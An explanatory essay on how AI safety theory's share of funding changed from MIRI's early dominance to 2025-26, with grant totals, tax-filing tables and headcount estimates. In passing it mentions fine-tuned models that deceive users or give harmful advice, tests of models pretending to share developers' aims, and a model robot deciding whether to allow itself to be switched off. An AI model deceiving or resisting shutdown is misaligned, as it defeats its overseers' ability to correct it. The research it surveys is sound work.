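# How the share of AI safety funding going to theoretical research has changed

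## What counts as theoretical research, and what is its share a share of?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their developers did not intend. In the mid-2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers worked mainly on mathematics, had the field's largest budget. By the mid-2020s, most of the money went to experiments on trained AI models, tests of what those models can do, policy work and training programmes for newcomers. AI companies also employed many of the technical researchers. How far theory's share of the money has fallen depends on what counts as theory and which spending is included in the total.

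### Theory and experiment

In *AI safety technical research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours places most technical safety work on a spectrum. At one end, teams experiment on current machine-learning models to find risks and ways to reduce them, which involves a lot of programming. At the other end, people reason about future systems, and many spend their days proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks.

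Work on "emergent misalignment" is clearly empirical research. Researchers further train a finished language model on one narrow antisocial task, such as writing code with hidden security holes, and then question it about unrelated matters. The model may give harmful advice, deceive its users or express sympathy for extremists, although nobody trained it to do so. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, describes this as a new line of work that quickly produced many results.

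The same survey classifies work on "tiling agents" as theory. The problem is how to ensure that when an AI system rewrites itself or builds a successor, the new version is still safe. A system that acts only on what it can prove would need a proof that whatever its successor proves is true before handing over to it. If both reason in the same formal system, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out such a proof unless that formal system is inconsistent. Theorists therefore look for a weaker kind of trust that an agent could justify. This work produces definitions and theorems and doesn't require training a model.

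Most work is harder to classify. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, lists the kinds of alignment research it wants to fund in *Our priority research areas*, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives the order as starting with information theory and cryptography, followed by game theory and learning theory, with interpretability and benchmark design near the end. The list doesn't mark where theory stops, so anyone who wants to calculate theory's percentage of funding has to choose a cutoff.

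### Where to draw the line

The narrow definition counts only agent foundations, the branch of theoretical research that MIRI began, on the mathematics of goal-directed agents. It covers decision theory (what it means for an agent to choose well), logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted), self-reference and related problems. It includes work on tiling agents and Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, an attempt at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

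The broad definition of theoretical research covers all AI safety work whose main product is definitions, proofs or conceptual analysis rather than experiments on trained models. All agent foundations work qualifies, and much other work might too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is the easiest of the doubtful cases to classify. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, testing it on a million randomly sampled inputs will probably reveal nothing. ARC's researchers want to estimate the probability of misbehaviour from the network's inner workings, by deducing how the statistical properties of the inputs carry through the computation. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes their current target as a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC calls this theoretical research, and the survey classifies it that way too. It belongs in the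 broad count but not the narrow one, because it studies neural networks rather than idealised agents.

Singular learning theory is harder to classify, because it is a mathematical theory that its users test on trained networks. In a neural network, many different settings of the internal weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, which classical statistics assumes does not happen. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to analyse such models and study which solutions training will favour. The nonprofit Timaeus applies it to safety, to try to trace how patterns in the training data shape the model's behaviour. Arb's reviewers put Timaeus under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. But Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest AI safety grantmaker, listed singular learning theory under "Theoretical study of inductive biases" in the detailed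 research areas for a 2025 call for proposals.

Shallow Review estimates that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs, one person's full-time work for a year) work on ARC's agenda, and 10 to 50 on the agenda that includes Timaeus. Not everyone in the larger group works on singular learning theory, but counting singular learning theory as theory could still add more people to that category than ARC employs on its agenda.

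Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided, is split in a similar way. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, on the premise that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Some researchers stage such debates with language models. Others try to prove that, with enough data and training time, the chance of unsafe behaviour converges to a tolerably low level. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, calls this an asymptotic guarantee. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so the theorists assume something about how training goes and prove the rest. The proofs count as theory on the broad definition, but the staged debates do not. Arb's reviewers divide the field in much the same way, with "Asymptotic guarantees" under theory and "Debate"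 elsewhere, though they list AISI researchers under both.

Most interpretability research is experimental, but a few researchers work on mathematical interpretability. They try to prove statements about what small trained networks do, on the hypothesis that a better understanding of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Open Philanthropy's call placed this work among "toy models", in its section on model transparency. Judged by its main product, the work is theory when the result is a theorem, even though the theorem concerns a trained model. It is also hard to separate from ARC's research. ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* that the most ambitious interpretability research is quite similar to ARC's own agenda and that people should analyse the two in the same way.

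Resolution is the borderline case that now affects the count most. Researchers from AISI and Timaeus founded it to pursue theory and experiments together, with AI systems doing much of the work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108M is firm and $52M depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution has not announced a split between theory and experiment. For any large mixed grant, it is sensible to give totals both with and without it, since the first overstates theory funding and the second understates it. The narrow definition helps little here, because Resolution lists agent foundations as an area of interest but gives no sum for it.

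### Who pays

Foundations, individual donors, governments and AI companies all pay for safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main individual donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, often to individuals. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly pay their own staff to do the research.

These sources sometimes fund the same programme. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with £27m for its first 60 projects and later rounds. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists foundations, other governments and several AI companies among the partners. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, which could easily be counted twice if government grants and company spending were added together.

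It is easy to make the same mistake with the biggest funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Instead of hiring any, the couple set up a joint project with the charity evaluator GiveWell. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them, though Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page also lists other funding vehicles and donors.

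So an "Open Philanthropy grant" and a "Good Ventures grant" are usually the same money. But Good Ventures may decline to fund a kind of work that Open Philanthropy's staff would recommend, and the staff must then find another donor or drop it. This became important in 2024, when Good Ventures narrowed what it would fund. Other donors are a growing alternative. They gave over $200M through Coefficient Giving in 2025, across all its causes, not just AI.

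### Three totals

Theory's share is a fraction, the money spent on theoretical research divided by a stated total. There are at least three reasonable totals.

The smallest denominator is technical grants, meaning outside funding for research on AI systems themselves, whether by proof or by experiment. A good example is Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, now on the web as Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40M across 21 research areas. Two of these areas, grouped under "Trust from first principles", were aimed at theorists. One was estimating rare misbehaviour, which ARC works on, and the other was studying inductive biases. Conceptual research on AI risk was also eligible, but the grantmakers warned that they would set a high bar for it. They preferred experiments wherever an experiment could answer the question, and saw a place for theory where it could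 not, such as when the answer depends on every possible input to a model.

The total for all AI safety grants is much broader than the total for technical grants. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list what Open Philanthropy valued besides technical safeguards: evaluations of dangerous capabilities, forecasting, journalism, think tanks, standards, fellowships and career advice. Hardly any of this could count as theoretical research as defined here, so funding it lowers theory's share of all AI safety grants but doesn't change its share of technical grants.

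The broadest total, grants plus company spending, is also the vaguest, because safety work inside a company is hard to separate from work on making the product behave as intended. Arb's reviewers estimated that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on adjusting models' outputs to follow instructions and avoid harm, mostly in the teams that finish models for release. Whether these people are doing safety research is a matter of opinion, and including their work makes the total much larger.

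Theory's share of AI safety grants falls whenever total grants grow faster than grants to theory, even if theory receives more money than before. Suppose theory receives $1M of $2M in grants in an early year and $6M of $200M some years later. Its funding has grown sixfold, but its share has dropped from 50% to 3% because total grants have grown a hundredfold.

The share in the later year also depends on which total is used. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $60M of the $200M went to technical research and that companies spent another $300M on safety.

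| Total (invented figures) | Size | Theory's money | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants | $60M | $6M | 10% |
| All AI safety grants | $200M | $6M | 3% |
| Grants plus company spending | $500M | $6M | 1.2% |

All three percentages are correct. A comparison over time goes wrong if the early figure uses one total and the later figure another.

A fall in theory's share therefore doesn't show that any funder decided to spend less on theory. New money for other work is enough to lower the share, as in the invented example, where the share collapsed although nobody cut anything. The share can also rise while theory loses money. If theory's funding then dropped from $6M to $3M while all grants shrank from $200M to $50M, theory's share would double to 6% in the year that theorists lost half their funding. Identifying a cut requires dollar amounts for each funder in each year.

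### Money and headcount

Often nobody knows what a line of research costs, and surveys count people instead. The two measures disagree because theory is cheap per researcher. A theorist needs a salary and not much else, whereas a team that experiments on models also has to pay for computing, for access to commercial models and sometimes for data from human workers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ten of them theorists, that each person costs $200,000 a year, and that each of the other 90 uses a further $200,000 of computing. Theory then has 10% of the people and about 5% of the money. (These figures are invented as well.)

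Differences in pay can widen the gap. Timaeus advertised research posts for early 2026 with salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area already earned $222,000 in 2020, according to a figure cited by 80,000 Hours. Leading AI companies often pay more than other technology firms.

Headcounts also have problems. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and Shallow Review's *Methodology* warns that the same person can appear under several agendas and that the categories change from year to year. A range such as 1 to 10 FTEs also allows a tenfold error.

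Theory may not stay cheap. Even in its early days, Timaeus wanted more computing power to test its mathematics on larger models. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with proofs and on hardware for experiments, and to pay its staff well above nonprofit norms. ARC is hiring someone to automate its research and to secure access to models and computing power. If more theory groups work this way, theory's share of funding could rise even if the number of theorists barely grows.

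## How much of the money went to theory while MIRI led the field?

MIRI accounted for about half of all AI safety spending in 2014 and 2015, and a little over a quarter in 2016. These shares are based on Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the field's budgets for those years. They only approximate the share spent on theory, because MIRI also paid for other things and some theorists worked elsewhere.

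### Farquhar's count

Farquhar included organisations explicitly trying to reduce the existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Where only part of an organisation worked on this, Farquhar estimated the size of that part. The count excludes mainstream computer science, even where it might turn out to be relevant. Farquhar tried to count money in the year it paid for work, not the year a donor announced it.

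The spreadsheet behind the count has a line for each organisation's programmes. In the table below, MIRI's figure is its main budget plus a small research grant listed separately. Technical spending excludes strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training.

| Year | MIRI | All AI safety | MIRI's share of all | Technical | MIRI's share of technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95M | $1.75M | 54% | $0.95M | 100% |
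| 2015 | $1.65M | $3.28M | 50% | $2.35M | 70% |
| 2016 | $1.84M | $6.56M | 28% | $4.66M | 39% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $2.08M | $9.09M | 23% | $5.66M | 37% |

The MIRI column is reliable. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list expenses of $0.95M, $1.65M, $1.76M and $2.12M for the four years. Judging by the 2016 figure, Farquhar seems to have counted the small grant twice, but removing the duplicate lowers MIRI's share by only about one percentage point.

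The totals are much less certain. For companies, Farquhar guessed how much time researchers spent on safety, partly from conversations with them, and multiplied it by $300,000 per researcher. If companies actually spent twice this estimate in 2016, MIRI's share of all spending drops from 28% to 23%. Farquhar calls the 2017 column "a very loose guess". It also omits the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that may have accounted for more than a tenth of the field's spending. Farquhar's charts include a guessed $1M for that organisation, for a total of $10.5M, which would make MIRI's share 20%.

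All these totals include company spending. Without it, MIRI's share of all spending was 64% in 2015, 37% in 2016 and a forecast 30% in 2017. Its share of technical spending outside companies was 100% in 2015, 60% in 2016 and a forecast 58% in 2017.

### Why MIRI's share fell

MIRI's budget nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but the field's total almost quadrupled. Of the extra $4.8M, about $1.6M went to safety teams in companies, $1.2M to technical research at universities, $0.9M to MIRI and $0.7M to strategy research. The remaining $0.4M went to ethics, outreach and rationality training.

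Most of the new university money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It awarded grants to around 30 small projects in 2015, and Farquhar assumed that the work began in 2016. One group studied how to predict when a neural network will be wrong, and another studied faster ways to verify AI systems that control physical machines. MIRI also received one of the grants.

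Company spending grew from nothing in 2014 to $0.7M in 2015 and $1.6M in 2016, when Google DeepMind spent $1M and OpenAI $0.45M. The teams were tiny, and DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, compared with seven research fellows at MIRI. Most of the DeepMind researchers had only just arrived, so the $1M may be too high for that year. Several researchers had also moved to companies from nonprofits, including MIRI itself. Farquhar warned that such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold without a matching change in what they achieved, so some of the fall in MIRI's share reflects higher pay.

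University centres were just starting. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in August 2016. It appears in the spreadsheet at $0.05M for 2016 and $0.5M for 2017. Its researchers worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour.

### Theory outside MIRI

Some of the money that reduced MIRI's share of funding went to theory. The spreadsheet gives little more than project titles, so any estimate for the broad definition is rough. Five of the university projects look mathematical or conceptual, including "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning" at Cambridge and "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" at Berkeley. Together they cost about $0.27M in 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a mixed case, but several of its early papers analysed mathematical models, including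 one of a robot that decides whether to let a person switch it off.

If all of this counts as theory, theory received 33% of all spending in 2016 and 31% in the 2017 forecast. Its share of technical spending was 46% in 2016 and 50% in the forecast. Theory's share of technical spending may therefore not have fallen between those two years, although MIRI's share did.

Counting the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as theory makes a bigger difference. Its researchers worked mostly on "macrostrategy", or large questions about humanity's long-term future, and did a little technical work. The macrostrategy work was conceptual analysis, though much of it was not about how to make an AI system safe. Including the institute would raise theory's share to 100% in 2014, when it and MIRI were the only two organisations in the count. The share would be 75% in 2015, 44% in 2016 and 45% in the 2017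 forecast. With or without the institute, the steep fall came between 2014 and 2016.

### What MIRI's budget paid for

MIRI's spending is only a proxy for spending on theory. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 puts research at $1.15M out of $1.76M, or 65%. Outreach cost $0.11M and fundraising $0.07M, which leaves $0.44M for general running costs. Research alone would be 18% of Farquhar's total for that year, but that comparison is unfair to MIRI because the other organisations' budgets include overheads. Outreach also overlaps with theory, since it included research workshops, three of them on agent foundations.

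In May 2016 MIRI also announced a second research agenda, on systems descended from present-day machine learning. A bigger change followed in 2017, which Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described in *2018 Update* (2018). Some researchers had begun to build software to test their intuitions and to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-correction method that trains modern neural networks. MIRI could now use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had only known how to speed up its work with an unusual kind of mathematician. It would also keep its results private by default.

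This work fits neither side of the usual division. Soares said it had the same purpose as agent foundations, which was "deconfusion", or getting to the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. But much of what the researchers produced was code, and outsiders could not see whether it led to definitions or proofs. Agent foundations research continued alongside it, and MIRI did not publish how much it spent on each. Its whole budget is therefore an upper limit on its theory spending from 2017 onwards, and the actual amount was probably much lower.

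MIRI's 2018 accounts show that its total spending is only a loose measure of its spending on theory. *2018 in review* (2019) reports spending of just over $3.75M, about $1M more than MIRI had planned. The tax filing gives $3.66M because accountants spread the cost of renovating an office over several years. Much of the extra money went on recruitment, including workshops for programmers and about $170,000 for nine interns. Another $300,000 or so went on securing and fitting out a new office.

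MIRI's highest-paid employee from 2018 to 2021 was Edward Kmett, a programmer who was developing a language for writing complex software with known properties. When it hired Kmett, MIRI (2018) described this project as outside its core research focus. Kmett's pay in 2021 was about $600,000, or 9% of MIRI's spending that year. Some money only passed through MIRI, including $100,000 that Open Philanthropy sent to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions such as when advanced AI might arrive.

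### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in August 2016, with $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5M a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against the larger grant mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, which it explained publicly.

MIRI had submitted five recent results that it thought particularly noteworthy. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics gave their opinions. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce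 in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Several facts limit what this verdict shows. MIRI had predicted that reviewers without time for much more discussion would probably be unimpressed, even if the research was going well. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's potential particularly tentative. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had not yet been written up, so no outside academic reviewed it.

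Open Philanthropy made this first grant of $500,000 partly because it thought it might be wrong about the papers, and partly for reasons that had little to do with them. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals when few others were writing about it, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review.

Logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty with probabilities that improve over time, at least partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed it very positively. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75M over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records that the funder was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but saw a stronger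 case that the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy was also making more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's next two general grants to MIRI were larger per year. It gave $2.65M over two years in 2019, including a top-up in November, and $7.7M over two years in 2020. A committee on support for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) set both amounts by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and the grants grew without any published finding that agent foundations had become more promising since 2017.

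Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6M in general support over the four grants. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant, plus the rest of the 2019 money, to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. This forecast was accurate, as the two sources came to about $8.8M, or about 61% of the $14.5M MIRI spent in those years. Good Ventures supplied most of the 2020 grant and listed its part as $6.24M in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

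### Rising budgets and the 2021 gifts

Private donors were just as important to MIRI's earlier growth. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of its contributions in 2017, when prices were high, and 23% in 2018. The table gives ProPublica's figures from the tax filings.

| Year | Income | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.1M | $0.9M | $2.2M |
| 2015 | $1.7M | $1.7M | $2.3M |
| 2016 | $2.4M | $1.8M | $3.1M |
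| 2017 | $5.9M | $2.1M | $7.6M |
| 2018 | $5.7M | $3.7M | $8.9M |
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.9M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $1.5M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

Most of MIRI's income in 2021 came from two gifts. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6M, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave $4.4M. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of their gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M from 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI's spending fell slightly in 2021 and stayed above $5M a year afterwards. Measuring theory funding by donations received would instead show a sharp peak in 2021, followed by a collapse.

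MIRI spent more than three and a half times as much in 2020 as in 2017. Farquhar's count stops at the 2017 forecast, so it is harder to say whether MIRI's share of the field rose or fell. For MIRI's $7.7M in 2020 to match its 23% share in that forecast, the field's total would have had to be about $34M.

The years of highest spending were not necessarily the best years for theory. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) who appears to work at MIRI described the research push of 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project with many people that produced essentially nothing, but separately praised the agent foundations team for a great deal of good research. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, before most of the new cryptocurrency money could be spent. It began turning to public communication and governance research in 2023 and closed its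 agent foundations team in 2024, so the $6.5M it spent that year is a very poor measure of funding for theory.

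## How large has theory's share been since 2022?

By 2022, MIRI's budget was no longer even a rough guide to theory's share of funding. In 2019, MIRI spent $6.1M, about 15% of the $40M that 80,000 Hours estimated effective altruists spent on AI safety that year. Total spending then grew, other theory groups appeared, and MIRI moved into other work. Most later counts of funding do not separate theory from experiment, so an estimate has to combine grant records with headcounts.

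### Totals for the whole field

The nearest successor to Farquhar's count is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025). McAleese added up the grants in the main funds' databases, counting only work on risks from advanced AI and leaving out Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid counting them twice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46M, SFF about $30M and the LTFF about $4.3M, for a total of roughly $80M.

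The FTX Future Fund, backed by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, awarded about $32M between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients may never have received their money.

Unlike Farquhar, McAleese counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so the annual totals fluctuate. The 2021 figure, for example, includes $11M that the Center for Human-Compatible AI would spend over five years.

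McAleese estimated spending on company safety teams by multiplying each team's estimated size by about twice the typical salary, to allow for benefits, offices and computing. The total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture was $32M a year, with a range of $19M to $54M. Much of the uncertainty is about whom to count, since the four teams might have had between 25 and 95 members in total. McAleese thought $32M was probably too low, because large companies spend so much on computing.

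McAleese does not divide any of these sums between theory and experiment. Some individual grants are easy to classify, such as the Future Fund's $1.5M for "alignment theory research" by Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell. That grant was about 5% of the fund's AI safety money.

### Open Philanthropy's technical grants

Thomas Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) separates out theory, but only for one funder. In October 2024 Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest into five clusters: empirical, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. Barnes spent a few hours on this, classified most grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors. Names are a particularly poor guide to theory, because a grant for "general support" could pay for proofs or experiments.

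Barnes found that Open Philanthropy made $28M of technical grants in 2024, of which 68%, or about $19M, went to evaluations. Most of these evaluation grants came from a single call for new language model benchmarks. Barnes's written findings don't include a figure for the theory cluster, but the remaining $9M also covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, fieldbuilding and several other kinds of work. Theory therefore received less than 32% of the total, and probably far less.

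Technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62.1M in 2022 to $43.4M in 2023 and a projected $10.8M in 2024. Most of that $51M drop must have come from empirical research and fieldbuilding, because MIRI, long the largest employer of theorists, never spent more than $7.7M in a year. The decline began before Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024.

The 2024 figures are somewhat too low, because Open Philanthropy had not yet published all its approved grants. It also ran many training programmes for technical researchers from a separate budget. But the size of the fall looks about right. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a 2025 news article, put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12M in 2024. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back,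 and added that Open Philanthropy had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

The figures for 2023 are harder to reconcile. If Open Philanthropy gave $46M to AI safety in total, as McAleese found, and $43.4M of that was technical work other than evaluations, less than $3M remains for policy and evaluations together, which seems too little. McAleese may have missed some grants, or the two sources may define the field differently.

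### What Open Philanthropy asked for

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14.5M through a call for proposals for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems", a condition that excluded most theory. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, 22 of whom were working on interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, better ways to use human feedback, or making AI systems truthful. Good Ventures' listing of the same title (2022) gives a total of $16.6M and includes recipients not on Open Philanthropy's list, such as Surya Ganguli at Stanford.

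James Payor, one of the remaining two recipients, has since published a result on tiling agents, so funding from a call for experimental work can go to someone who also does theory.

The 2025 call was much larger, at about $40M over five months, and more open to theory. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) starred eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. Two of the 21 were aimed at theorists, and it starred the one on rare misbehaviour but not the one on inductive biases. The other seven favourites were mainly experimental, such as trying to break models' safeguards or testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

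Agent foundations was not on the list. The closest areas listed were conceptual research on AI risk and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", and Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding either. It said that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of importance, and that it expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas.

In the call, Open Philanthropy nevertheless argued for theory. It said that many current safety techniques would probably fail on systems much more intelligent than people, and that replacing them seemed to require "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

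Its grants to theorists around this time include $1.65M to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists another such grant, $1.56M to Timaeus. Together they equal about 8% of the $40M, though neither was necessarily a response to the call.

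### Counting researchers

Headcounts cover more of the field than any one funder's grants do. In September 2025 McAleese listed 67 active technical AI safety organisations and estimated that they had 604 FTEs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a figure for each organisation, so it is possible to calculate theory's share of the researchers.

| What counts as theory | Organisations (FTEs) | Total FTEs | Share of 604 |
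|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) | 8 | 1.3% |
| The above plus ARC | ARC (4) | 12 | 2.0% |
| The above plus doubtful cases | Timaeus (8), ACS (5), PIBBSS (5), Simplex (2), ARIA (1) | 33 | 5.5% |

CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's research group. ACS, a group in Prague, studies systems of many interacting agents, and PIBBSS brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. Both do theory as well as other work. Simplex uses ideas from physics to interpret neural networks. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

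The table excludes MIRI because McAleese marks its technical programme as closed in 2024. With its ten researchers, agent foundations would have had 18 of 614 FTEs, or 2.9%. Closing that one programme therefore cut agent foundations' share of the field by more than half.

McAleese checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made a self-described intuitive guess. Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised the numbers for past years and suggested the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. A larger total would reduce theory's share, unless the count misses theorists at the same rate.

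It does miss many of them. It leaves out most independent researchers and lists ARIA as a single person, although ARIA funds 22 theory projects, mostly at universities.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts people by research agenda instead of by employer, so it can include independent researchers. Its theory section has estimates for eight agendas, including tiling agents, corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets people correct it) and natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts). These estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, which would be 2% to 12% of McAleese's 604. The higher figure is probably much too high, because the same names recur under several agendas, but the total also leaves out the general "agent foundations" entry, for which the review has no estimate.

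Tax returns give a rough idea of how much less theorists cost than experimenters. McAleese calculated from them that MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, compared with 3.3 times for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that experiments on trained models. If salaries are equal and these two organisations are typical, an experimenter costs about twice as much as a theorist. The 5.5% of researchers in the widest count would then receive about 2.8% of the money for technical research, and the 1.3% who work on agent foundations would receive about 0.7%.

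### Other funders of theory

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives theory a much larger share than these averages. In its 2025 round it recommended $34.3M in grants, of which 86% was for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists seven grants to people and groups working on agent foundations, worth $1.67M in total, or nearly 6% of SFF's AI funding. The largest was $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research programme, and others went to CORAL, Payor, John Wentworth, David Lorell and a new network for agent foundations researchers. Eisenstat, Payor, Wentworth and Lorell do not appear in McAleese's headcount, which is one reason to think it undercounts theorists.

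On the broad definition, grants to Timaeus, the Topos Institute (which applies abstract mathematics to complex systems) and two smaller groups bring the total to $2.4M, or 8%. Adding all the money for PIBBSS and ACS brings it to $4.1M, or 14%. Most of PIBBSS's $1M was conditional on other donors also giving, so SFF may pay less than that. MIRI's $1.6M does not belong in either total because by 2025 MIRI worked mainly on communication and governance. Counting MIRI as a theory organisation would almost double SFF's apparent support for agent foundations.

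The British government has also become an important source of money for theory. ARIA's £59M Safeguarded AI programme set out to build AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety. Its 22 theory projects are meant to supply languages that people, and later AI systems, can use to describe the world, state what counts as safe and check proofs. Most of the teams specialise in logic, probability or category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety falls most clearly within agent foundations.

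ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025 because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to build better mathematical tools than to develop specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA cancelled an £18M machine-learning strand and later made cybersecurity the main application. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (May 2026) keeps theory as a separate strand. But much of the programme now aims to prove that ordinary software is correct, which is only partly AI safety research, so it would be wrong to count the full £59M as theory funding.

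UK AISI's Alignment Project is closer to the subject. It chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications and gave each between £50,000 and £1M. UK AISI describes three of the projects in detail, and they show how mixed the programme is:

- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are modelling how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. This is theory.
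- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and will test it on sizeable models. This is theory and experiment together.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that proposes hypotheses and checks them. This is mostly engineering.

UK AISI has not broken down the £27M (about $36M) into theory and experiment. If a quarter of it pays for theory, that is about $9M, more than five times what SFF gave to agent foundations in 2025. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

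Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has put less into theory. Its first AI safety programme gave $10M to 27 projects in February 2025. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (Schmidt Sciences, 2025) describes their purpose as finding well-founded methods for testing and evaluating models. A larger call in 2026 offered grants of up to $5M for research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced systems (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Theorists could apply, but the call reserved no money for them.

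### The share in 2025 and 2026

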